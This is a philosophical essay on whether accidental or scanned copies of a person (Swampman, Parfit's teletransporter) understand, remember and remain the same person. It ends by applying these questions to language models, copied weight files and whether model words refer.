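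This is convincing about Becky, but she saw the hammer hit the chestnut, whereas the copy has had no contact with the Comanches. The copy still has a better chance of counting as understanding on Belkoniene's account than on Pritchard's. Belkoniene's account requires evidence that makes it reasonable to expect the explanation to be right, and a grasp of how one thing depends on another. If apparent memories count as evidence, the copy has both.

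Belkoniene also concludes that a person can understand something despite intervening luck, but never as well as possible. The argument relies on cases with two correct explanations, in which the person has found only one. This does not fit the copy, whose account of Comanche history is as complete as the original's. However, the copy has no good answer to how it found out. That matters a great deal if we are asking whether it knows the history, but much less if we want someone to explain it to us.

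### Playing the piano

Suppose the original also plays the piano, and her copy plays a Chopin nocturne perfectly. Leclerc cites Ryle's remark that, in one important sense, to know is to have "learned something and not forgotten it". The copy has learned nothing, so in this sense it does not know how to play.

Leclerc adds that an ability is an acquired capacity, so nobody can have one without having existed earlier. He relies on Chisholm's idea of a "rooted" property, one that a thing can have only if it also exists at some other time. Examples are being divorced and taking a second holiday in the same place. Leclerc counts knowing the meaning of a word as a rooted property too.

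Ryle's remark is hard to reconcile with his comparison of skills to the brittleness of glass, since new glass is as brittle as old. He may only have meant to describe one common use of the word "know". Leclerc's claim about abilities is stronger and less plausible, since spiders can spin webs without learning how. We say that someone can play the piano because of what they will do if we give them one, whereas calling someone divorced depends on a past event. Words such as "trained" and "experienced" do describe a person's past efforts, and they don't apply to the copy.

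Leclerc also objects that using words creatively requires a speaker to see how a new situation resembles earlier ones, and the copy has had no earlier ones. A pianist sight-reading an unfamiliar piece might similarly rely on its likeness to pieces she has played before. But her past practice helps her only through what it has left in her brain and muscles, and her copy has all of that. It will recognise a pattern of chords she knows as quickly as she does, although it has never encountered the pattern before.

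Some philosophers, including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, think that know-how is knowledge of facts. On their view, someone who knows how to play a trill knows that a certain way of moving the fingers is a way to play one. Luck then seems to threaten the copy's know-how as much as its beliefs about Euclid, since the copy has the right idea about trills only because of the lightning. If luck does rule out know-how, the copy could play the nocturne without knowing how to play it, which is counterintuitive.

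Yuri Cath has argued against this view with a more ordinary example. A resentful author fills a household manual with false instructions. At the printer's, a computer error replaces one volume's entry on changing a light bulb with random text that happens to be correct. Cath thinks a person who reads and follows this entry knows how to change a light bulb, even if luck prevents them from knowing that this is the way to do it. If he is right, the copy can know how to play a trill from the start; otherwise, it may only need to play one first and hear that it came out right.

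The copy seems to have a pianist's skill, and not only a pianist's movements, because it can adjust its playing to what happens. If a key sticks, it presses harder or changes its fingering. It can also slow down for a singer who is short of breath, or go back and repeat a passage that went badly. Nobody thinks that a mechanical piano playing from a paper roll has a skill, although it also moves the right keys at the right times. If a key sticks, it carries on as before.

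J. Adam Carter and Joshua Shepherd argue that an agent's control over an intentional action keeps the action from succeeding by accident, and that this control requires neither knowledge of facts nor know-how. Although the copy acquired its ability by accident, it does not hit the right notes by accident, so it really is playing the piano.

Extending Euclid's proof takes skill too. Suppose the original has never considered whether infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do, and someone asks the copy. After some thought, the copy tries multiplying a list of these primes together, then multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1. The primes 3 and 7 give 83, a new prime of the right kind.

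The copy then works out why the method always succeeds. The new number is odd and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. If all its prime factors left a remainder of 1, so would their product, so at least one of them must leave a remainder of 3. That prime cannot be on the list, because no prime on the list divides the new number.

Next the copy tries the same idea on primes that leave a remainder of 1, adding 1 at the end. Starting with 5, it gets 21, which is 3 × 7, and neither factor leaves a remainder of 1. It sees that multiplying two numbers that each leave a remainder of 3 can give a number that leaves a remainder of 1, so this version of the proof fails.

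After the lightning created it, the copy worked out a theorem that its original has never thought about. The copy now knows and understands this theorem, and can remember learning it. The original would have reasoned in the same way if someone had asked her.

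## Copies made from the original, memory and personal identity

The accidental copy really does remember working out its new theorem, because it was there at the time. It only seems to remember the lesson on Euclid, which took place before the lightning. A copy that a machine made by scanning the original would also have appeared after the lesson, but the lesson helps to explain why that copy can give the proof. If the original had never studied mathematics, the machine would have built a copy that couldn't prove anything about primes, whereas what the original studied made no difference to the accidental copy.

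Anyone who thinks that a thing's inner organisation or present dispositions settle what it understands has to treat the two kinds of copy alike. The scan can matter only if understanding depends on the past.

### What a scan passes on

We can only infer what Davidson would conclude about a scanned copy. He thought Swampman needed time to acquire a causal history, and a scanned copy might too. But the copy already has a causal history of a sort, since houses shaped the original's habits with the word "house" and her habits shaped the copy's.

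Davidson asks for more than this, because he wants at least some of a speaker's words to come from direct contact with things. The scanned copy got all its words from the original. Davidson could insist that every speaker needs direct contact of their own, or he could accept that the original's contact counts for the copy too.

Davidson's comparison with sunburn leaves the same choice open. Suppose the machine scans a woman with sunburned shoulders. Her copy's shoulders will also be red and peeling, and the sun will be among the causes, although it never shone on the copy. Some people would call this sunburn and others wouldn't. Calling it sunburn fits better with Davidson's reason for caring about the past, since he thinks the causes of a word help settle what it applies to. Unlike Swampman's, the scanned copy's word "house" has houses among its causes.

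Millikan's theory gives the scanned copy a stronger case, though this too is an inference, since she doesn't say so in *On Swampkinds*. Millikan thinks that copying holds a species together, much as it does a single person: "John tomorrow will be a sort of copy of John today." Swampman was connected with the rest of us only by stipulation, but the scanner really does connect the copy with the original. If humans salivate at food, the original probably does, and the copy will too because the machine built it to match her.

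The copy's heart also has predecessors that natural selection favoured, namely the original's heart and those of her ancestors, so it is arguably *for* pumping blood. Millikan mentions that biologists require dogs to be born of other dogs, and nobody gave birth to the copy. But a heart could inherit a function by an unusual route even if biologists did not count its owner as a member of the species.

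A scan can also preserve knowledge that the accidental copy lacked. The accidental copy believed that the proof is Euclid's, but was right only by luck. The scanned copy believes it because a teacher told the original and the machine passed the belief on unchanged, much as memory does from one day to the next. If the machine usually copies accurately, a reliabilist can say that the scanned copy knows whose proof it is. If the original learned about the Comanches from a well-researched book, her scanned copy is like a reprint of that book, whereas the accidental copy is like Grimm's swampbook.

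### Remembering a lesson

It is harder to say whether the scanned copy remembers the lesson. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published the best-known causal theory of memory in 1966. Leaving out some details, they held that a person remembers an event only if:

1. They now represent the event.
2. They experienced it when it happened.
3. Their experience caused the present representation, by way of a trace that lasted from then until now.

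The third condition requires the cause to work in the right way. Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, describes one of Martin and Deutscher's cases. Someone tells a friend about an event, forgets it completely, and then hears about it again from the friend. Their new knowledge can be traced back to their own experience, but they don't remember the event. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a similar example. A climber's companion shouts something just before the climber falls and is knocked unconscious, and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. People never remember the last few moments before such a blow, so his apparent memory must come from what his companion told him.

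The accidental copy fails the second and third conditions. The scanned copy has a much better claim to meet the third, because the machine rebuilds the trace itself, including details the original has not thought about for years, rather than retelling the lesson as a friend would. Martin and Deutscher allowed for unusual ways of storing traces. They imagined creatures who remember as we do, but only while they carry metal boxes they receive at birth. If a box can hold part of what a creature needs to remember, perhaps a scanner's records can too.

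Recent critics of the causal theory of memory object that many past experiences can shape a single trace, which makes it hard to say which experience the trace preserves. Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory* defends the theory against them. Whoever is right, the scanned copy is no worse off than the original, since the same mixture of lessons shaped the traces in both.

The second condition involves identity, because the scanned copy attended the lesson only if it is the same person as the original. Shoemaker introduced quasi-memory to avoid building identity into the idea of memory. Quasi-memory is like memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. He considered two versions, which give different results for the accidental copy.

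In the weaker version, a quasi-memory only has to match an experience that somebody had. The accidental copy therefore quasi-remembers the lesson, because its apparent memory matches what the original saw and heard. But Shoemaker showed that people could learn little from this kind of quasi-memory. Suppose you seem to remember a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the bottom. The first half might match what one person saw, and the second half what another person saw of a different stone on a different hill. Your quasi-memory would be accurate even if no stone had ever rolled all the way down a hill.

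Place names would not help either. If a remote galaxy contained a city exactly like New York, the match between your quasi-memory and New York could not alone settle which city you quasi-remembered. Similarly, the accidental copy's apparent memory matches the original's lesson, but it would match any exactly similar lesson just as well, so there is no good reason to call it a memory of her lesson.

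In the stronger version, the past experience must also have caused the quasi-memory through the right sort of causal chain. The accidental copy therefore quasi-remembers nothing from before the lightning. The scanned copy quasi-remembers the lesson, provided that a scan is the right sort of chain. Shoemaker wanted these chains to resemble those of ordinary memory as closely as possible, but he gave no general account of which ones qualify.

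Parfit gives an example of how quasi-memory could be informative. Jane lets surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. She has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember a flash of lightning in Venice that forked and struck both a bell tower and the funnel of a tugboat. Paul says he saw this, and he has kept a newspaper that reported it. Parfit thinks Jane should conclude that she knows how the lightning looked to Paul.

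Someone who clearly remembers shouting doesn't normally have to ask who shouted. Jane does, and so would a scanned copy that knew where it came from. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, points out that from a quasi-memory of doing something, I can infer only that somebody did it, not that I did.

Some philosophers doubt that quasi-memory makes sense. Morgan argues that no one could stand in a memory-like relation to another person's past. If so, the scanned copy remembers the lesson only if it is the same person as the original. *Further thoughts on memory* discusses a different worry from Marya Schechtman, who thinks that the content of a memory depends partly on the rest of a person's psychology, so some of it would be lost if the memory were transplanted from Paul to Jane. This is a reasonable doubt about Jane, but it hardly affects a scanned copy, which receives the rest of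 the psychology along with the memory.

Shoemaker also suggests that the stronger kind of quasi-memory may simply be memory. If surgeons moved the two halves of a person's brain into two new bodies, and both patients described her past as their own, he would not find it unnatural to say that both remember it "from the inside". In this sense, the scanned copy remembers the lesson even if it is a different person from the original.

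### The teletransporter

The best-known thought experiment about a scanned copy comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He imagines entering a cubicle on Earth and pressing a green button. A machine destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record travels to Mars by radio, which takes three minutes, and another machine builds a matching brain and body out of new matter. The person who wakes up there seems to remember pressing the button and has the same cut on his lip that Parfit got while shaving that morning.

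In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit discusses teletransportation, in which one machine destroys a person's body on Earth and another makes an exact copy on Mars. Some people think this would just be a fast way of travelling. Others believe that anyone who tried it would be making a terrible mistake, because the person on Mars would be a mere replica.

In a second version, which Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves the traveller's brain and body intact. When he complains that the machine isn't working, the attendant tells him that it is, and that he can soon talk to himself on Mars. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. On a screen, his replica promises to love his wife, help bring up his children and finish his book. The traveller and his replica seem to be two people, since the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself.

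Parfit nevertheless argues that the dying man's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival. He thinks what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, with the right kind of cause. A later person is connected to an earlier one if, for example, the later person remembers one of the earlier person's experiences, carries out one of their intentions, or still holds one of their beliefs. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such connections. I may remember little of what I did on any day twenty years ago, but on each day since then I have remembered much of the day before.

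This argument cannot show that a copy understands anything, because that is one of its premises. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) says he assumes that his replica would be psychologically just like him. Davidson denies that Swampman is psychologically just like Davidson. If Swampman has no beliefs, it cannot hold any of Davidson's, so there is no psychological continuity between them for anything to cause.

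### The right kind of cause

Assume from here on that both kinds of copy have thoughts. Parfit distinguishes three views about which causes of psychological continuity could make a later person the same as an earlier one:

- **The normal cause.** This includes the continued existence of the person's brain, so neither copy is the original.
- **Any reliable cause.** An accurate scanner qualifies, but lightning in a swamp does not.
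- **Any cause.** This adds, for instance, a faulty scanner that scrambles ninety-nine passengers in a hundred but happens to get this one right.

The accidental copy does not qualify even under the third view, the most permissive of the three. For Parfit, an apparent memory counts towards continuity only if it depends causally on the earlier experience. The lightning that caused the copy's present state does not provide this dependence, because nothing in the original's life had any effect on the copy.

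Scott Campbell dropped the causal requirement altogether in a 2005 paper, and Brueckner and Buford criticise his approach in *Against Psychological Sequentialism* (2013). Without that requirement, an accidental copy could continue its original's life, and so, it seems, could an exact match that formed by chance in another galaxy billions of years after the original died. It is hard to see why the original should care about such a match any more than about a stranger who happened to resemble her.

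Parfit thinks we need not decide between the normal cause and the others. He compares the choice to deciding whether artificial eyes would let a blind person see. Such eyes might one day send the optic nerve the same signals that natural eyes would. We could refuse to call the result seeing because of its unusual cause, but it would be just as good. The comparison is persuasive for the scanned copy, because artificial eyes respond to what is in front of them, as a scanner responds to the person inside it. The accidental copy's memories are more like random flashes that happen to match the view, and Parfit's comparison gives no reason to think such flashes would be as good as sight.

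Other philosophers think that psychological continuity is not enough, whatever causes it. Under what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, a person lasts only as long as enough of their brain survives to be the brain of a living person. Animalists hold that each of us is a human animal, and a machine that builds a body out of new matter makes a new animal. Sauchelli notes that someone could accept that the teletransporter is reliable and still count the traveller and the replica as different people, because they share no part of a body. Parfit later moved closer to this view of identity. Olson (2015) quotes him as requiring that the continuity have its normal cause, "enough of the same brain".

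The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person continues as their closest continuer. Someone is a continuer only if their features came about because of the earlier person's features, which excludes the accidental copy. A scanned copy may be the closest continuer if the machine has destroyed the original, but not if the original walks out of the cubicle. This gives the natural answer in both of Parfit's cases. It also means that whether the person on Mars is the traveller depends on what has happened to somebody else on Earth, which many people find hard to accept.

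| What makes someone the same person | Accidental copy, original destroyed | Scanned copy, original destroyed | Scanned copy, original survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same brain, body or animal | Different person | Different person | Different person |
| Psychological continuity with its normal cause | Different person | Different person | Different person |
| Psychological continuity with a reliable cause | Different person | Same person | Different person |
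| Psychological continuity with any cause | Different person | Same person | Different person |
| Psychological continuity without a causal requirement | Same person | Same person | Different person |
| Being the closest continuer | Different person | Same person, if the copy is close enough | Different person |

The psychological views in the table also require that the continuity does not branch, so none of them counts the copy as the original while the original is still alive. Someone who believes in souls could give any of these answers, depending on where the soul went. Parfit notes that Locke and Kant saw a difficulty here, since a series of souls could pass memories from one to the next without anyone noticing the change.

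Parfit thinks there may be no real disagreement about the first machine. Suppose a club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start one with the same name and rules. If the old rules did not cover this, we can know everything that happened without knowing whether it is the same club. Parfit thinks the same is true of the person on Mars. Calling him the traveller and calling him someone else exactly like the traveller are two ways of describing the same events.

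### Whether understanding depends on identity

Teachers and pupils can understand the same proof, so understanding it doesn't require being one particular person. The operation that divides the original's brain suggests that someone can have even the understanding she gained from her lesson without being her. Suppose both patients wake up able to give Euclid's proof and to say why it would fail if step 2 added 2 instead of 1. One of them may be asleep while the other plays the piano, so they are two people and cannot both be identical with her. It would be arbitrary to say that only one of them understood the proof.

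Discussing a similar case in 1976, Parfit considered the conclusion that the original person's relation to each survivor contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Lewis counted two people all along, who shared everything up to the operation, as two roads may share a stretch before they fork. On this view, both patients attended the lesson. But how we count them doesn't affect what either can explain now, so we can settle whether they understand the proof without first deciding how many people there were.

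A gradual version of the teletransporter also separates the questions. Parfit imagines scientists replacing some percentage of a person's cells with exact duplicates. If they replace 1 per cent, she obviously survives. If they destroy her whole brain and body and build new ones, many people think she dies. If there were always a definite answer in between, some percentage would be safe and a slightly higher one fatal, though no test could reveal where the line was. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range, there is no answer to whether she survives.

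There does seem to be an answer to whether the resulting person understands Euclid's proof. Someone with half the original's cells and half new ones can follow each step, and will answer the question about adding 2 as well as the original did. The scientists make the new cells to match the original's, so even someone who thinks understanding depends on the past has some reason to accept this.

A person can also lose the understanding and remain the same person. A stroke might leave the original unable to follow the proof, but nobody would think the original had died. Parfit's psychological view has the same implication, because it requires only enough psychological connections from each day to the next. He suggests that at least half the usual number would be enough, and forgetting one proof breaks very few of them.

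Whether a person could survive losing all of their understanding is more controversial. In an example that Parfit takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a surgeon tells a prisoner that during a painful operation he will erase the prisoner's memories, then give him apparent memories of Napoleon's life, and finally give him Napoleon's character. None of this seems to give the prisoner a reason to stop dreading the pain. Williams concluded that the person in pain at the end would still be the prisoner, although nothing was left of his psychology. Someone who believes that identity consists in psychological continuity has to deny this.

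On some theories, whether a copy is the original depends partly on whether it understands anything. If psychological continuity makes someone the same person, a being that understood nothing could hardly be the original. On an animalist view it could be, since a human animal can stay alive in a permanent coma. But none of these theories implies that a copy must be the original to understand what the original understands.

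### Promises, marriages and proofs

Identity matters more when the copy talks about itself. Suppose the original promises to meet a friend's train, then uses the scanner that leaves her alive. Her copy seems to remember making the promise, intends to keep it, and understands it as well as she does. But the friend made the arrangement with the original and can blame her if nobody turns up. If the scanner had destroyed the original, people might expect the copy to keep her promises whatever they thought about identity, much as heirs pay the debts of the dead from what they inherit.

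"My wife" is similar. It was hard to say whether Swampman was thinking about Davidson's wife or her sister Elise, because it had never met either of them. If a machine had scanned Davidson, the copy's thoughts would have come from his years of living with his wife, which is a good reason to say that they are about her. The copy could then think truly that *she* was in the garden. But "my" refers to whoever is speaking, and unless the copy is Davidson, it has never married anyone, so it would be wrong to call her "my wife" even though it understands the phrase.

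Parfit also describes a train of thought that begins on Earth and ends on Mars. Just before pressing the button, the traveller thinks that snow is falling. His replica wakes up and thinks, "So it must be cold." The replica believes it had both thoughts, but if it is a different person, it had only the second.

Suppose a mathematician has worked for months on a new theorem and has only the last step of the proof left when she is copied. Her copy wakes up, sees how to finish and says, "I proved this." If the copy is a new person, it has proved only the last step, though it could check the others that afternoon. A committee awarding a prize for the proof would have to decide whether the copy was the original, but the copy could explain to a student why the theorem is true in either case.

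## What the question means for language models

Copying a language model takes a single command, whereas nobody can build a scanner that copies a person. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT all use one. A current model asked for Euclid's proof will give the steps and explain why the proof fails if step 2 adds 2 instead of 1. If a pupil did this, it would be good evidence that the pupil understood the proof.

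Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, suspects that serious people in 1960 would have said that such a machine could think. Because the behaviour is so good, doubters often point to how models came about. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses several such arguments. According to one, fluent talk is evidence of understanding only in something that has taken part in ordinary conversation, where each speaker keeps track of what the other means, and models learned to talk differently. According to others, training already explains what models do, so we needn't suppose that they understand anything. But schooling explains why the original can give Euclid's proof, and nobody concludes from this that she doesn't understand it.

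Swampman is the obvious test for such arguments because he behaves like his original but has no history. A language model is almost his opposite, since it has nothing like a human body, but its words come from billions of sentences that people wrote, often about things they had dealt with first-hand.

Even if Davidson is right that Swampman understands nothing, Swampman would solve every problem that Davidson would have solved. So someone who denies that a language model can think because of its history can't conclude from this that it will fail whenever it has to reason through an unfamiliar case. Masley notes that people who deny that AI can think often draw this conclusion.

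Training starts with a network of simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer splits a text into words or parts of words and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers, which adjust each list to reflect the words before it, and the network then gives a probability to every word that could come next. After "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the network should give a high probability to "way". If it doesn't, the training program changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this across an enormous amount of text. Developers usually then fine-tune the model by having people or other AI systems rate its answers and changing the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The result is a file of weights, which normally stay fixed while the model answers questions.

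### Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They also imagine that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this.

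Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. His "Peano" refers to Peano anyway, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to the man himself. Now suppose that a model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. The argument that its word refers too has three steps:

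1. What a name refers to depends on the history that connects a community's use of it with a particular thing. A speaker needs no experience of the thing and hardly any true beliefs about it.
2. The texts that a model learns from have histories of this kind.
3. So if the model belongs to the community that produced those texts, its "Peano" refers to Peano.

This is a good answer to people who say that a model receives only the shapes of symbols, which cannot determine what the symbols stand for. The symbols have a history whether or not the model can discover it. But Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community.

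They compare it with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. If he learned to use it well, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. This shows that a speaker doesn't need ordinary senses to refer to someone, though a sceptic will point out that Izzy has a human brain.

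Another doubt is that speakers have to intend to use a name as others do. Neither Luke nor a child needs to think about their community to do this, so the intention can only be implicit. Ants clearly don't have it. It is hard to say whether models do, but Mandelkern and Linzen warn against asking more of them than we ask of children.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's words can refer to things even if the model isn't a thinker like us. A photocopy of a letter about Peano is also about Peano, because a causal chain links it to the original. They say the same of the words produced by a very simple program that chooses each word by looking up what followed the previous thousand words in existing text, since it ends up copying passages verbatim.

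*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a language model's output doesn't inherit meaning from its training text the way a photocopy does from its original. People can read the output as English, but then the meaning is ersatz, because readers supply it. The paper imagines a community that speaks English\*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings for its words. If the model had been trained on the same strings of words in English\*, it would presumably have turned out the same, so what the words meant made no difference to it.

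The objection may succeed against Lederman and Mahowald, whose argument relies on a model being causally sensitive to whether its texts are intelligible. It is weaker against an externalist, because English\* is another version of Twin Earth. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) describes two physically identical thinkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, that take in and produce only text. He says that "water" refers to H2O for the thinker on Earth and to XYZ for the one on Twin Earth.

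None of this shows that a model understands its words. The photocopied "Peano" also refers to Peano, though the photocopier understands nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

### Training in place of selection

A language model does much more with a word than a photocopier does. Teleosemantics, which ties content to past selection, offers one explanation of why that might matter. Although a model never evolved, training shaped it.

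In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss an imaginary program called SmartCredit that judges who is likely to repay a loan. Programmers label old cases "high risk" or "low risk", and training adjusts the weights until the program's output matches the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training connects the output to the property of being high risk, much as a naming ceremony connects a name to a baby.

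It is hard to settle exactly what a program's output means. If a programmer wrongly labels three people, A, B and C, as high risk, the output might mean *high risk*, or it might mean *high risk or one of A, B and C*, which is the disjunction problem again. Cappelen and Dever would choose the interpretation that gives the program's users the most knowledge. They also consider several possible sources of a program's purpose, including its designers' intentions, its own survival and the goals of people and program working together, but they don't decide between them.

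Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that learning to predict words doesn't give a model any function that involves the world, because a model could learn just as well from texts in an invented language whose words stood for nothing. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière had suggested that fine-tuning could supply the missing function when people reward true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor part of training could determine whether a model's words mean anything, since models wrote impressive text without it.

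In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training is enough like natural selection to satisfy a teleosemanticist. Changes to the weights aren't random as mutations are, but both training and natural selection keep what works. Keeping track of the world could also be a good way to predict words.

Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or described the board. A second program learned to tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or blank, and was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed that activity to match a different board, the model's predicted moves changed too. They had also left out of its training every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings. The model did equally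 well on those games, for which a lookup table would have had no entries.

The invented language is therefore not a decisive objection. Selection favours whatever helps frogs reproduce, and catching food helps them do that, so their signals can be about food. Similarly, Othello-GPT's internal states can have the function of tracking the board, because it came to predict moves by tracking the board.

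Most text depends on the world less reliably than legal moves in Othello depend on the board. If most articles about Peano made Luke's mistake, training would reward a model for repeating it. This kind of training favours tracking what people write, which often requires tracking the world but sometimes conflicts with it. So fine-tuning that rewards true answers may matter more than Grindrod allows, even if it is a small part of training.

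Grindrod still believes that models produce meaningful language, and defends this with theories about words rather than thoughts. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished people who keep a name connected with its bearer, because they can meet and recognise him, from people who only pick up the name and what others say about him. Everyone alive today is in the second group when it comes to Aristotle, but we can still use his name. A model is in that group for every name it uses, and it can use those names too.

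On the other theory, Millikan's, words survive because they do something useful for speakers and hearers, and each new use gets its meaning from the line of earlier uses it comes from. The ants' trail is not part of any such line. A model produces a word partly because it has learned a great deal about when and why people use that word. So there is more reason to think that a model's first "house" means something than that Swampman's does, because Swampman's word did not come from anyone's earlier use.

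### Drifting gas

Abram Demski keeps the idea that meaning depends on a kind of purpose, but does not require that purpose to be biological. In the blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski proposes that a thing means whatever it is optimised to reflect, and distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is *historically* optimised if an actual process, such as training or natural selection, fitted it to the world. It is *structurally* optimised if its present structure looks as though such a process had shaped it. A trained model is optimised in both senses, while Swampman is at first optimised only structurally.

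Gas fills so much of space that somewhere its atoms will briefly drift into the shape "1+1=2". These marks fit the facts perfectly, so a structural account has the awkward consequence that they mean one and one make two. One might reply that the best way to predict gas is to assume that it moves at random. Demski answers, with some hesitation, that this is true of gas in general but not of this patch at this moment. On a historical account the marks mean nothing, but Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing either. Demski concludes that we can choose whichever account gives the verdicts we want.

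James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, objects that the structural account is no longer teleosemantics, because history no longer determines a thing's content. Demski accepts that Diacoumis is probably right about the label. Another reader says that Swampman does have an optimiser, the person who invented him. Most randomly formed brains that could speak English would talk nonsense, so someone had to pick one with sensible beliefs. This is a good reason to expect nonsense from a real swamp person, but choosing a sensible brain as the example doesn't change that brain.

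It is more helpful to look at how Swampman differs from the gas. Another comment on the post notes that Swampman's brain, like a frog's, contains mechanisms that produce signals and mechanisms that use them. The gas contains neither, so we can say that Swampman has thoughts without saying that the gas contains a message. In defense of the role of history, Demski makes the related point that Swampman's brain will start correcting his thoughts as soon as he looks around, whereas the marks in the gas will disperse.

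The comments also distinguish original meaning from intrinsic meaning, which people often confuse. Meaning is *original* if it did not come from anything else that had meaning, and *intrinsic* if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A model's meaning is not original, because people wrote the texts it learned from. It could still be intrinsic, since children also learn their language from other people and then mean things by it themselves.

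Large models trained on different data tend to converge on which inputs they treat as similar. Some researchers infer that the models are coming to represent the same underlying reality. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) reply that a match between two models doesn't settle what the states of either are about. They use Swampman to ask whether content needs a particular origin, and they favour Shea's account, on which learning can supply content, so models could have it without having evolved. Exact copies support their main point, because two identical files would match perfectly on any measure of this similarity, even if their different histories gave their states different content.

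### Two files

Copying a trained model's file to a second machine produces a scanned copy. Cappelen and Dever imagine that a network in Oslo learns to recognise photographs of ducks and that someone then emails it to Austin. They ask whether its output there is still about ducks. They leave this open, and suggest that the answers to many such questions may depend on what people decide as they get used to these systems.

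This question seems easier than that. Most people who use a model are using a copy of the file that training produced. If copying destroyed meaning, hardly any model in use could mean anything, however it was trained. Some of the content can differ between copies, though. In another of their examples, a program called Lockdown reports whether it is safe to go outdoors. "Safe" means safe in Oslo when Albert runs the program there, and safe in Stockholm when Beth runs it in Stockholm.

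Suppose a fault fills a disk with random bits that happen to match the trained file exactly. For a one-gigabyte file, the odds against this are about 1 followed by 2.4 billion zeros to one. While this accidental copy sits on the disk, it resembles the writing in the gas, because nothing produced it for a purpose and nothing is using it. Once a machine runs it, it resembles Swampman, because it answers questions by the same steps as the trained model.

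| What meaning or understanding depends on | Copied file | Chance file |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, inner organisation or structural optimisation | As much as the trained model | As much as the trained model |
| The causal powers of a brain | None | None |
| Evolution alone | None | None |
| Learning words in direct contact with things | None, unless the writers' contact counts | None at first |
| The history of the words | Refers if the trained model does | Refers to nothing until it gets words from people |
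| Functions that come from training | As much as the trained model | None until something stabilises what it does |

At first, the chance file's "Peano" has no more connection to Peano than the ants' does. But if a user's question mentions Peano, the name comes from a person whose use of it leads back to him. One sentence was enough for Luke, so the file might refer to Peano in its first reply, though anything it added about his life would be right only by luck. If it then brought up Gödel, whom nobody had mentioned, that name would still have no history connecting it to Gödel.

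Functions would probably take longer to acquire. Swampman's brain changes as he learns, whereas the file's weights normally stay fixed. On Shea's account, the file's users might do the stabilising in place of learning. If they kept and copied the file because its answers were good, the copies would exist because of what the file does. This crude kind of selection wouldn't require any change to the weights.

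Understanding mathematics depends less on a mind's history than understanding other subjects does. Chalmers argues that a being with no senses and no input could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes, though it could think about water or Barack Obama only by description. He does not claim that language models think. But if the trained model understands Euclid's proof, it is hard to see what the identical file produced by chance would lack once it was running.

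### Copying and resetting

In *AIs are not people*, an essay about consciousness and moral status, Belrose (2026) argues that it counts against AI systems that people can copy, reset and repeat them endlessly. Living things keep gaining experiences and forgetting old ones, and they have no backup. Belrose adds that only history separates real banknotes from counterfeits and knowledge from lucky guesses. Someone could argue in the same way that nothing copyable understands anything.

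The examples about history don't support that conclusion. They give a reason to distrust the chance file, whose statements about Peano's life are true only by luck. Copying gives the copied file the history that the chance file lacks.

Whether a thing can be copied also depends partly on what machines exist. If engineers finished a working scanner tomorrow, the original could then be copied, but it would be strange to say that she had therefore stopped understanding Euclid's proof. Belrose could answer that no scanner could ever capture a living body, while a program is by nature an abstract pattern. But then the objection is to programs themselves, as Searle's was, and the fact that they can be copied is only a sign of what is wrong with them.

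A model that starts afresh with each conversation cannot remember the last one or build on a theorem it worked out there. People with severe amnesia have much the same limitation. If the original forgot every evening what she had done that day, she could still explain the proof the next morning, though she would not remember having explained it before.

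## How far judgements about copies can be trusted

Nobody has met an accidental copy of a person, so nobody can check a judgement about Swampman against a real case. Some judgements follow from a theory of meaning that is supported on other grounds. Others rest on little more than what seems right to someone imagining the case, which may be better evidence about that person than about understanding.

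### Cow-sharks and magnets

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) explains why he doesn't take such cases seriously. He grants that they resemble real experiments, which change one factor and keep the others the same. Block's lookup machine keeps a person's replies but removes nearly all the inner structure, while Swampman keeps the structure too and lacks only the past. But the result of a thought experiment is an intuition, and it is hard to control how much people's imaginations affect it. Someone who pictures Swampman as a film monster lurching out of the mud may be more likely to deny that it has thoughts than someone who pictures it complaining about the roof.

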